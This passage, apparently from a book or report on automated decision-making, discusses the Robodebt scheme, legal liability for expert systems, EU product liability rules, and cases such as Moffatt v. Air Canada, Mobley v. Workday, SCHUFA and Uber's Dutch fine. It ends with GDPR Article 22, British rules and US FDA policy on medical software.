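The benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, whereas the tax records often gave only a total for the year. The program filled this gap by averaging. Take a simplified benefit of $500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar that someone earns above $200. A shop assistant with casual work earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and claims nothing. In the other 13 she has no shifts and correctly receives $500 each time. Her tax record shows that the shop paid her $26,000 that year. The program divides this by 26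 and assumes that she earned $1,000 every fortnight, which would have reduced her benefit to

$500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $200) = $100

It therefore concludes that she received $400 too much in each of 13 fortnights and owes $5,200. In fact she owes nothing.

Officials had sometimes averaged incomes before, but a person had worked on each case. Staff chose which discrepancies to pursue, contacted the recipient, and could ask the employer for pay records. They handled about 20,000 cases a year. According to the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation, the department expected the new system to handle about 783,000 in 2016–17. The increase was possible because recipients now did the checking. The department asked them to confirm or correct the tax figures online. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that might be several years old, the system averaged their income and raised a debt, generally without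 any official examining the case.

A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". An annual average could not prove what someone earned in a given fortnight. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that debts based on such averages would not be consistent with the law. The Daily Aus' *Govt makes $475 million settlement for Robodebt victims* notes that the commission also criticised officials for giving "little thought" to how the scheme would affect recipients.

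The commission named the people it thought responsible. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, took the proposal to cabinet. His officials had first told him that it would need new legislation and later that it would not, and the commission found that he allowed cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why their advice had changed. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme, did nothing of substance when she received information that it was unlawful, and that Alan Tudge, a later minister, abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Morrison and Tudge rejected these findings. In 2024 a separate inquiry by the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had broken the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times.

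Many people were involved, and the royal commission took almost a year to establish who had known what. But there was no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described, because the rule was simple enough to explain in a sentence and the program did what its owners had approved. Senior people had been warned that it was unlawful, had the power to stop it, and were required by their jobs to act.

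Robodebt gives some support to the advice-only rule. An official who had asked the shop for the assistant's payslips would have seen that she owed nothing, and officials handling 20,000 cases a year could have applied even a bad rule to far fewer people. Staff could also object, as Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, did in 2017 when she warned her superiors that the scheme was producing false debts. They did not stop it, so having staff who would object was not enough. If managers had told officials to treat the average as proof, an official's signature would not have made the debts lawful.

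The government has now paid or promised compensation several times. It provided a $1.8 billion package between 2020 and 2022, mostly refunds and cancelled debts. This included about $112 million from a first class action settlement, which Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* describes as similar to the interest people could have earned on the money they had repaid. That settlement did not account for what the royal commission later uncovered, SBS reports, and the claimants appealed.

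The Federal Court approved a new settlement of the robodebt class action on 23 June 2026. It provides $475 million in compensation, $13.5 million for the applicants' legal costs and up to $60 million for running the scheme, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that about 125,000 people registered, so the average compensation would be about $3,800. The lead applicant, Katherine Prygodicz, had twice faced demands for a debt of more than $14,000. The administrators expected to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

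*Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, in the Deniliquin Pastoral Times, puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. Taxpayers bear that cost, so even very large payments do not hold the individuals who approved or defended the scheme accountable.

### What responsible management requires

Australian agencies had advice on avoiding much of this eight years before Robodebt began. In 2007, the Ombudsman's office and three other bodies prepared the first edition of the Better Practice Guide on automated decisions, which included a checklist of 120 questions for people who design and run such systems. The 2019 edition keeps most of the same principles, but its checklist is not mandatory.

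The guide's basic requirement is that a named person be responsible for decisions. McMillan, launching the first edition, said that even where the law allows a fully automated decision, the system should identify an officer who bears ultimate responsibility for it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman suggests that legislation should name a position, such as the head of the department. But someone who is nominally responsible for millions of decisions a year may know almost nothing about any of them. A bank would do better to name one person for personal loans and another for overdrafts, each senior enough to change the rules and close enough to the work to see the results. Naming the person who controls the rules also makes it harder to put all the blame on a clerk.

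Where people still make or approve decisions, the system should check that they have the authority. The Ombudsman wants the system's records to show how each decision compares with the officer's delegation, the document that gives the officer power to decide. If a loan officer may approve loans only up to £5,000, the program should not let her sign for £8,000.

Every rule also needs an owner, who links it to the section of the law or policy it comes from, tests it on cases with known answers, and updates it when the law changes. The owner of Robodebt's averaging rule would have had to find a legal provision that allowed an annual average to prove fortnightly income. There was none, so an honest search would have exposed the problem before the first letter went out.

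An audit trail lets others reconstruct what happened. It should record the facts, the rules, the outcome and any reasons an official gave, and users should not be able to alter it. The system also has to keep old versions of its rules, because an agency may need to decide a backdated claim under last year's law. *Moral control and ownership in AI systems* (Gonzalez Fabre, Camacho Ibáñez and Tejedor Escobar, 2020) argues that when several machines pass information to one another, people can keep moral control only if they can trace each machine's inputs, processing and outputs. This matters even for simple programs. In Robodebt, the next system turned a correct annual figure from the tax office into a false fortnightly one.

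The Ombudsman also recommends keeping trained officers who can decide cases by hand and explain the result. Keeping them costs money while the system is working, but without them managers may be unable in practice to exercise Kuflik's power to withdraw the system's authority.

Finally, somebody must be responsible for reviewing outcomes and acting on them. Complaints help, but they miss people who pay a false debt because they assume the government must be right. Random samples can find some of these cases. If 40 of the program's 800 refusals each month are wrong, a reviewer who picks 20 at random has about a 65% chance of including at least one, and one who picks 60 has about a 96% chance. The reviewer may then have to telephone the applicant to recognise the mistake, because a refusal will look correct if the file lists only "two missed payments".

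## Who is liable when an expert system causes harm

A manager who carefully reviews a program's refusals may deserve no blame for missing a mistake, but the person it harms may still want compensation. Mykytyn, Mykytyn and Slinkman (1990), in *Expert Systems: A Question of Liability?*, warned companies that the knowledge engineers who build a system, the experts whose knowledge goes into it, and the people who use it could all face claims. They thought courts might come to see expert systems as stores of knowledge and experience rather than as passive software. Their framework covers a system's development, the legal problems that can arise, and the precautions they recommend.

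Hyman (1988), in *Liability and risk management for defective expert systems*, thought the key issue for medical systems would be how to divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the person who acts on the advice. That division depends on the kind of claim the injured person brings.

### The forms of liability

Four kinds of claim matter most. The details vary between countries, and a customer may also have rights under a contract.

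| Form of liability | Whom it reaches | What the injured person must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Anyone who owed the person a duty of care | The defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have, and this caused the harm |
| Professional negligence | Doctors, accountants and other professionals | The defendant fell below the standard of a competent member of the profession, and this caused the harm |
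| Strict product liability | Manufacturers, and sometimes importers and sellers | The product was defective and caused the harm, even if everyone was careful |
| An employer's liability for its staff | The organisation | An employee committed a legal wrong, such as negligence, in the course of the job |

An employer can be liable for wrongs its staff commit even if it chose, trained and supervised them well. But this form of liability requires a wrong by a person, and the law doesn't treat a program as a person. An organisation therefore can't be liable for its program's negligence in this way.

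Builders of expert systems mainly face claims for negligence and strict product liability. *A Framework to Limit Systems Developers' Legal Liabilities* (Bordoloi, Mykytyn and Mykytyn, 1996) lists poor testing, inadequate warnings and failure to use state-of-the-art technology among the possible causes of such claims.

### A dosing system that ignores the kidneys

Suppose that a software company builds an expert system to set doses of an antibiotic, using rules supplied by a pharmacologist, and sells it to a hospital. The kidneys remove this drug from the body, but none of the rules considers how well the patient's kidneys work. The system sets a dose of 350 mg every 24 hours for a patient with weak kidneys. In a healthy person, almost none of one dose would remain when the next was due. In this patient half of it remains, so just after the fifth dose her body contains

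350 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16) ≈ 678 mg

This is nearly twice the intended amount. The drug damages her inner ears, and she permanently loses much of her hearing.

Suppose first that the system only advised, and a physician ordered the dose it recommended although blood tests in the patient's file showed poor kidney function. The patient has a strong claim against the physician for professional negligence, because a competent physician would check kidney function before prescribing such a drug. The physician could reply that other competent doctors also trust the system. That defence might help if the system had made an obscure mistake, but checking kidney function is too basic a precaution for it to excuse the omission.

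If the hospital employs the physician, it is also liable for the physician's negligence. Many doctors in American hospitals are independent contractors, so the hospital may not be liable for their negligence, though some courts still hold it liable if the patient reasonably believed the doctor was on its staff. The hospital may also have been negligent itself, for instance if it bought the system without testing it on a case involving weak kidneys.

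The builder was probably negligent in leaving out a standard precaution and missing the omission in testing. The patient could also claim that the system was a defective product, if the law where she lives treats software as a product.

The pharmacologist is harder to sue because she never met the patient. The patient would have to persuade a court that an expert who contributes to a program owes a duty of care to everyone it is used on. If the pharmacologist explained the kidney adjustment and the engineers left it out, she is probably not liable. The claim could therefore depend on a record of who supplied and approved each rule.

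Now suppose the system decides the dose and sends it directly to a pump. The physician chose only the drug, so the patient has a claim against the physician only for some other failure, such as putting someone with known kidney disease on the automatic system or ignoring her complaint of ringing ears. The builder can no longer argue that a doctor should have caught the mistake. The hospital has no careless prescriber to answer for, so the patient has to show that the hospital itself was careless in choosing, testing or supervising the system. She probably could here, since a single test case would have exposed the missing rule. The pharmacologist's position changes little, although a court might expect more care from an expert who knew that nobody would review the doses.

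Whether the system advises or decides matters more when its mistake is harder to foresee. Suppose its dosing rules fail only when a patient has a rare combination of three conditions, which no reasonable test would have included. The builder, the pharmacologist and the hospital were all careful. If the system only advised a physician, the patient could still win by showing that a competent physician would have noticed that the dose was wrong for her. If the system set the dose itself, nobody was negligent, and she gets nothing unless strict product liability applies.

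Using expert systems only as advisers gives an injured patient one more person to sue, which is a reasonable legal argument for it, but a weaker one than it looks. Her claim against the physician succeeds only if the physician should have noticed the system's mistake. If a competent physician would have missed it, she is no better off than if the system had decided alone. A law that made the builder or the hospital pay for harm without proof of negligence would protect her whether the system advised or decided.

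### Why builders liked the advisory role

When a physician decides whether to follow an expert system's advice, the system's builder can argue that the physician's decision caused the harm and that its product only provided advice. American builders can also cite the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a drug company usually meets its duty to warn patients by warning the doctors who prescribe the drug.

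Neither argument would help the builder of the dosing system much. Courts can hold two careless parties liable for the same injury, and the builder can foresee that a busy physician will sometimes accept a bad recommendation. The learned intermediary doctrine also requires an adequate warning to the doctor. The builder's position would be much better if the screen displayed "not adjusted for kidney function" than if it showed only a dose, which gives the doctor no warning.

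Blame can fall heavily on users, as a case in Panama shows. In 2000 and 2001, staff at the country's National Cancer Institute gave 28 patients too much radiation, and several died. The hospital calculated treatment times with a conventional planning program, not an expert system. The program accepted the way staff entered data about the metal blocks that shield healthy tissue, but calculated the wrong times from it. Investigators from the International Atomic Energy Agency found that nobody had checked the results by hand. In 2004 a court in Panama convicted two of the hospital's physicists. American regulators had also obtained a court order against the supplier in 2003.

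### Why the organisation gains less

An advisory system protects a hospital much less than it protects the builder, because the hospital usually pays for its physicians' mistakes. Suppose a court awards the deaf patient $600,000 and puts 50% of the fault on the builder, 30% on the physician and 20% on the hospital itself. The hospital pays the physician's share as well as its own, so it owes $300,000. If the builder then persuades an appeal court that the physician should have caught the error, and the court cuts the builder's share to 20%, the hospital owes $480,000. In places where each defendant is liable for the whole sum, the hospital may have to pay all $600,000 if the builder goes bankrupt.

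The hospital can try to shift some of this cost by contract. In *Legal liability and system safety applied to expert systems*, Hyman, Johnston and Spar (1989) expected contracts for expert systems to raise problems over specifications, acceptance testing and maintenance. A hospital could require the builder to test the system on patients with weak kidneys and to reimburse it if a missing rule leads to a claim. But a builder that has sold the same system to 200 hospitals may not agree to cover all of them.

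Advice also creates evidence that a patient can use against the hospital. If the system recommends a lower dose and the physician ignores it, the record will show that the physician was warned. To test how such evidence might affect jurors, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed an abnormality (*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, 2025). In the version about a brain bleed, 73% sided with the patient if an AI system had detected the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too.

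Following an expert system's advice is not always a defence. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults cases in which a physician's treatment harmed a patient. When an AI system had recommended standard care, physicians who accepted the advice attracted less blame than those who rejected it. When it had recommended something unusual, physicians gained no similar protection by rejecting the advice and giving standard care. The study concerned AI advice in general rather than expert systems in particular, and it used short written cases, whereas a real jury would hear expert witnesses for days.

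An organisation may also be liable for failing to use a good expert system, so it can't avoid these risks just by doing without one. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), about tugs that lost two coal barges in a storm in 1928. The tugs had no working radios, so their captains missed weather warnings that led other captains to take shelter. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

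A patient could argue that a hospital was negligent in letting physicians calculate doses by hand when a cheap and reliable program would have caught the mistake. This claim could be hard to win, because courts usually judge doctors by what competent doctors do and give less weight to what they could do with better equipment. The claim gets stronger as more hospitals adopt such a program. It applies whether the program advises physicians or makes the decision itself. If evidence showed that a dosing system made fewer mistakes alone than when physicians could overrule it, a patient could claim that the hospital was negligent in letting them overrule it.

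### Whether software is a product or a service

The patient's strict liability claim depends on an old dispute over whether software is a product or a service. Courts developed strict liability for products such as cars and bottled lemonade, partly because a manufacturer can test its goods and spread the cost of injuries over all its customers. People who provide services, including lawyers and doctors, are normally liable only if they were negligent. Software has features of both. A company may sell thousands of identical copies to customers who can't inspect the code, or it may write a single program for one client, much as a consultant would write a report. Expert systems are especially hard to classify because people buy them for the specialist knowledge they would otherwise get from a professional.

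One of the best-known American rulings on this question is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. A federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in the book as a product. Earlier courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the judges said a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, whereas a book is like instructions for using one. They added that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be a product, but they did not have to decide that question.

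The builder of the dosing system would compare it to the mushroom guide, while the patient would compare it to the chart. The patient seems to have the better argument, because the physician used the system to calculate a dose rather than to learn pharmacology. The patient's argument is even stronger if the system controlled the pump.

A similar distinction arose in an English contract case, *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Ltd* (1996). The council had bought a program that overstated its population by nearly 3,000, so it set its local tax too low and lost money. One appeal judge said that a disk containing a program counted as goods but the program itself did not. The council still won most of its claim, because the judge thought that a contract to supply software normally includes an implied promise that it will work. The supplier's contract limited its liability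 to £100,000, but the courts refused to enforce that limit.

American law has no single answer, because product liability is mostly state law. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), an influential summary by the American Law Institute, defines a product as a tangible item but extends the term to other things distributed and used in a similar way. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims over a chatbot that her son had used before his suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. This early ruling concerned a language model and does not establish how courts will treat a rule-based system, in which a missing dosing rule, for example, could be described as either a design fault or a false idea about medicine.

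Even where software counts as a product, strict liability would rarely help the patient against an American hospital, because courts usually treat hospitals as providing a service. It would not help someone refused a loan, because American product liability generally excludes purely financial losses.

### The EU's new rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines software as a product under European Union liability law, whether a customer installs it on a computer or uses it over the internet. This definition covers both hand-written rules and modern AI models. The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text covered only products from after 9 December, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a briefing by an international law firm, notes that a later correction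 changed this to after 8 December. Systems put on the market earlier stay under the 1985 directive unless someone substantially modifies them.

The most important change for the patient with weak kidneys is that the builder of the dosing system can be liable without proof of carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The builder may escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific knowledge available, but doctors have known for decades that weak kidneys clear some drugs slowly.

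The builder can't escape liability by blaming the physician, either. The European Parliament and Council say in the preamble that a third party's acts or omissions should not reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defective product. A warning alone does not make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes users' lapses of concentration. A builder that knows physicians often approve doses without reading them would struggle to call this misuse. It also can't exclude its liability to the patient by contract. The learned intermediary argument would therefore protect a builder much less in Europe than in the United States.

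Under the same text, a hospital that develops an expert system for its own use is a manufacturer, even if it never sells a copy. A buyer can also become one by substantially modifying a system outside the original builder's control. This is a practical risk with expert systems because their rules are easy to change. If the hospital's own staff deleted the kidney rule, the patient might be able to sue the hospital as the manufacturer of the altered system.

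The old dispute continues on one point because the directive excludes information. A dosing handbook published as an e-book is not a product, but a program that applies the handbook to patients is. The law is less clear when one company sells an empty expert system shell and another sells a file of dosing rules to load into it. The second company could argue that it supplied only information, though the rules' only purpose is to make the program produce doses.

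Injured people also get help with evidence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), a summary by lawyers at Covington & Burling, explains that a court can order a company to disclose documents. The court may also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. This presumption should matter less for expert systems than for learned models, because once the builder discloses an expert system's rules, a pharmacologist, for example, can see that none of them mentions the kidneys.

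However, the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination is not enough for a claim on its own. Most of the people whom expert systems harm in offices, such as someone who wrongly loses a benefit or a loan, would therefore have to rely on other laws.

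Another proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove negligence in claims about AI, including some discrimination claims, but the European Commission abandoned it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were split in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back.

Each member state also has to write the product liability directive into its own law, and many are late. In August 2026, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026) points out in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament five days before the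 deadline. A directive does not normally create duties between private parties until a state implements it. A patient who sues a software company in a country that has not done so may therefore have to rely on the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

National laws will also differ. Freeman and colleagues report that Finland's draft does not let manufacturers argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, while most of the other countries they list keep this defence. In Finland, the patient with the rare combination of three conditions could therefore win even if no expert had known about the danger.

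### Air Canada's chatbot

Claims about financial loss and discrimination have had to rely on other kinds of law. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Moffatt bought flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied in time. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page stating this policy.

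In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to check one part against another.

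Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 and should have paid $979.48, so the tribunal awarded the difference of $650.88, plus interest and fees. Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it was using, so the chatbot may have followed fixed rules or a learned model, but this made no difference to the result. In the commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the lawyer Barry Sookman sees the ruling as a small step from earlier law on companies' liability for their pre-programmed automated tools.

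The reasoning in Moffatt v. Air Canada is hard to fault, although a small claims decision does not bind other courts and the airline defended itself poorly, relying on contract terms it did not produce. The chatbot only advised Moffatt, who decided whether to buy the tickets. An organisation can therefore be liable for its system's advice even when a person makes the final decision, especially if that person is a customer who has no way of knowing that the advice is wrong.

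### Workday's screening software

*Mobley v. Workday* is about whether a software supplier can also be liable for discrimination. Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, who is black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used it and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He claims Workday's AI tools, which are learned models and not expert systems, discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

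In July 2024 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was liable as the employers' agent because they had delegated part of their hiring to its software. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a review by an employment law firm, attributes the ruling partly to the court's wish to avoid loopholes in liability. Lin contrasted Workday's alleged role with that of a company whose spreadsheet employers use to sort applicants by criteria they set themselves. On that reasoning, a firm that sells an expert system shell is probably not liable as an agent if the employer writes all the rules, but a firm that supplies the rules for rejecting people is in a position closer to Workday's.

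In May 2025 the judge let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025) reports her finding that the software's rankings could amount to a hiring recommendation. The case could be very large, since Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in the period concerned.

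Workday tried to end the age claim in January 2026, arguing that the federal age discrimination law does not let applicants sue over a neutral practice that harms older people more. Two federal appeals courts had agreed with that reading, according to the trade publication HR Dive, but the California court had rejected it in 2017. After the judge ruled on the motion in March, employment lawyer Heather Bussing concluded in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that not much had changed.

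A further ruling in June 2026 allowed most of the disputed claims to continue. On *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, Elizabeth Underwood explains that Workday had argued it could not be liable under California law unless the employer using its software was also liable. The judge disagreed, because an agent that carries out hiring work for an employer can be directly liable for its own discrimination. The judge also dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants and struck out allegations about Workday's hiring of its own staff, since neither was in the earlier complaint.

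The lawsuit still appeared to be under way in late 2026, and none of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates. They do suggest that "we only recommend" is a weak defence for a supplier whose recommendations determine which applicants an employer sees. Even if the supplier is liable, rejected applicants can sue the employers separately under the same discrimination laws.

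## Laws that reserve decisions for people

Applicants like Mobley can sue only after a program has screened them out. Other laws specify in advance which decisions an organisation may not leave to a program. These laws differ so much in where they draw the line between advising and deciding that the same loan program could count as an adviser under one law and a decision maker under another.

### Article 22 and its French origin

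France adopted one of the earliest rules of this kind in its data protection law of 6 January 1978. When a decision involved judging a person's behaviour, courts could not base it on automated processing that profiled the person. Government offices and private firms could use such a profile, but not as their only basis. An employer could therefore take a program's advice about a job applicant, but a judge could not take its advice about a defendant. People also gained a right to know and challenge the information and reasoning behind an automated result used against them.

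In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as long as the scores did not determine the sentence.

The French rule for offices and firms spread through Europe, first in a 1995 directive and since May 2018 in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice reads this as a ban, which applies even if nobody complains. There are three exceptions:

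- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests
- the person has explicitly consented

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The limits are stricter for sensitive data, such as health information. The article covers any automated processing of personal data, so it applies to a bank's five hand-written rules as well as to a language model.

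Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation might try to avoid it by having a clerk click "confirm" on every case. European data protection regulators tried to prevent this in guidelines they revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, an organisation can't escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A loan officer deciding a case herself would also need enough time to consider the data, but the passage does not mention time.

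### When a score is the decision

When one company calculates a score and another company's employee decides what to do with it, the first company can say that it only supplies information, and the second that a person decides. The Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency.

A bank had refused a loan to someone known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied a poor credit score. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

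The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in the law, because OQ could not use Article 22 against SCHUFA and the bank could not explain a score whose calculation it had never seen.

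SCHUFA's program only supplied information, the most modest of the five roles a bank can give its loan program. The court still treated it as making decisions because of how banks used that information. If one bank refuses everyone below a certain score and another treats the score as one factor among ten, the same score could be a decision at the first bank and advice at the second. This is awkward for a supplier, which may not know how its customers use its scores. It is also realistic, because an applicant whose score settles the matter gains nothing if the contract between the supplier and the bank calls the score "advice".

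The court did not define "strongly". It also did not have to decide what happens when a bank uses its own program and its own officer, as in the loan example. The older question of whether the officer has a real part in the decision still applies there.

In February 2025 the same court strengthened the right to an explanation. In a case involving Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian business, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. A rule-based expert system has an advantage because a command like MYCIN's HOW already lists the rules behind a finding. A bank using such a system would still have to explain those rules in words an applicant can follow.

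### The fine on Uber

The largest penalty so far for automated decisions concerned drivers for the ride-hailing company Uber. It followed complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary published by the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

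Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or when customers' ratings were too low. Unnecessary detours were one ground for suspicion, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The regulator found that the software could also block an account permanently if the driver's ratings stayed low.

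It found that the decisions met both parts of Article 22. They were solely automated, with a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, France's data protection authority. They affected drivers significantly because a driver with a blocked account cannot take passengers or earn money. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the process. In a decision dated 17 August 2026, it fined the company €824,990,000.

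Uber called the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It also said that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That would make the fine about €6.5 million per driver, but the count of 126 covers only one year and one reason for blocking people. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* notes that the authority has not published a total for all the automated suspensions. The authority calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's turnover in 2025, so the fine could be large even if few drivers were affected. By 8 October Uber had stopped the violations and appealed, according to the EDPB, and no court had given a final ruling.

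The temporary suspensions may matter more to other organisations than the disputed permanent ones. On the Dutch authority's reasoning, a temporary block is itself a decision if it stops somebody's income, although many managers would regard it as a precaution until a person can look at the case. A bank that lets a program freeze accounts on suspicion of fraud would therefore need one of the three exceptions, even if an officer reviews every frozen account the next morning.

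In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud. Uber argued that a team of its employees had examined the cases, but the judges thought that the employees' part, as far as Uber had shown, was little more than symbolic. In practice, Uber, which had the records, had to show that a reviewer had done something useful.

### Proposed changes in the EU and new rules in Britain

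The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, likewise complained that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

The governments of the member states were more cautious. The Council of the EU's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), proposes keeping the ban and its exceptions but clarifying when an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract. Regulators have read that word strictly, so a bank whose loan officers could decide an application themselves would struggle to argue that it needs a program to do so. Under a draft that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in May, the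 fact that a human could also take the decision would not stop the organisation from automating it. A bank could then let its program refuse loans under the contract exception, and an applicant's main protection would be the right to have a person review the decision.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the European Parliament can begin only when the Parliament has settled its own position. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form.

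Britain kept a copy of the GDPR when it left the EU and has already changed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with rules that took effect on 5 February 2026. Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

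Organisations may now take most such decisions without fitting them into one of three exceptions. They must tell people about the decision and let them give their views, have a person intervene and contest the result. The old ban now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data.

Suppose a bank's program, with no officer involved, refuses the applicant who missed two payments while she was in hospital. In the EU, the bank needs an exception to do this. In Britain it no longer does, but it must let her reach somebody who can reconsider. If the bank improved the program by adding a rule that excuses payments missed during a hospital stay, the program would be using health data, so the stricter British rules would apply and the bank would probably need her explicit consent. The law therefore makes it harder to automate the kind of exception that would make the program less brittle. There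 is a good reason to protect health data, but it doesn't imply that the program decides worse when it has them.

### Medical software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published a draft policy on computer products in 1987 and revised it in 1989. The FDA did not intend to actively regulate programs that allowed for "competent human intervention" before they could affect anyone's health. A medical expert system that suggested an antibiotic to a physician would usually qualify, because the physician could check the suggestion against her own experience, but a program that controlled a drug pump would not.

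The FDA's draft policy gave builders another reason to prefer the advisory role, because calling a program an adviser could spare them from having to prove to the agency that it was safe and effective. The policy relied on a competent person intervening when necessary, an assumption that later experiments on over-reliance called into question. The FDA never finalised the draft and withdrew it in 2005.

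Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that gives recommendations to health professionals is not a medical device if the professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to "rely primarily" on it. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly.

The antibiotic dosing system that ignores the kidneys would probably fail this test if it displayed only "350 mg every 24 hours". It would be more likely to pass if it also showed the physician the rules, the patient's data and a warning that it had not considered kidney function. Hand-written rules are easier to display than the workings of a learned model, so the test favours the older kind of expert system.

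The FDA's guidance on decision support, finalised in 2022 and revised in January 2026, adds that a professional may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation when the decision is urgent. Software that warns of a crisis within minutes can therefore count as a device even if it fully explains its recommendations. Under the 2026 revision, the agency no longer intends to enforce its device rules against software because it offers a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

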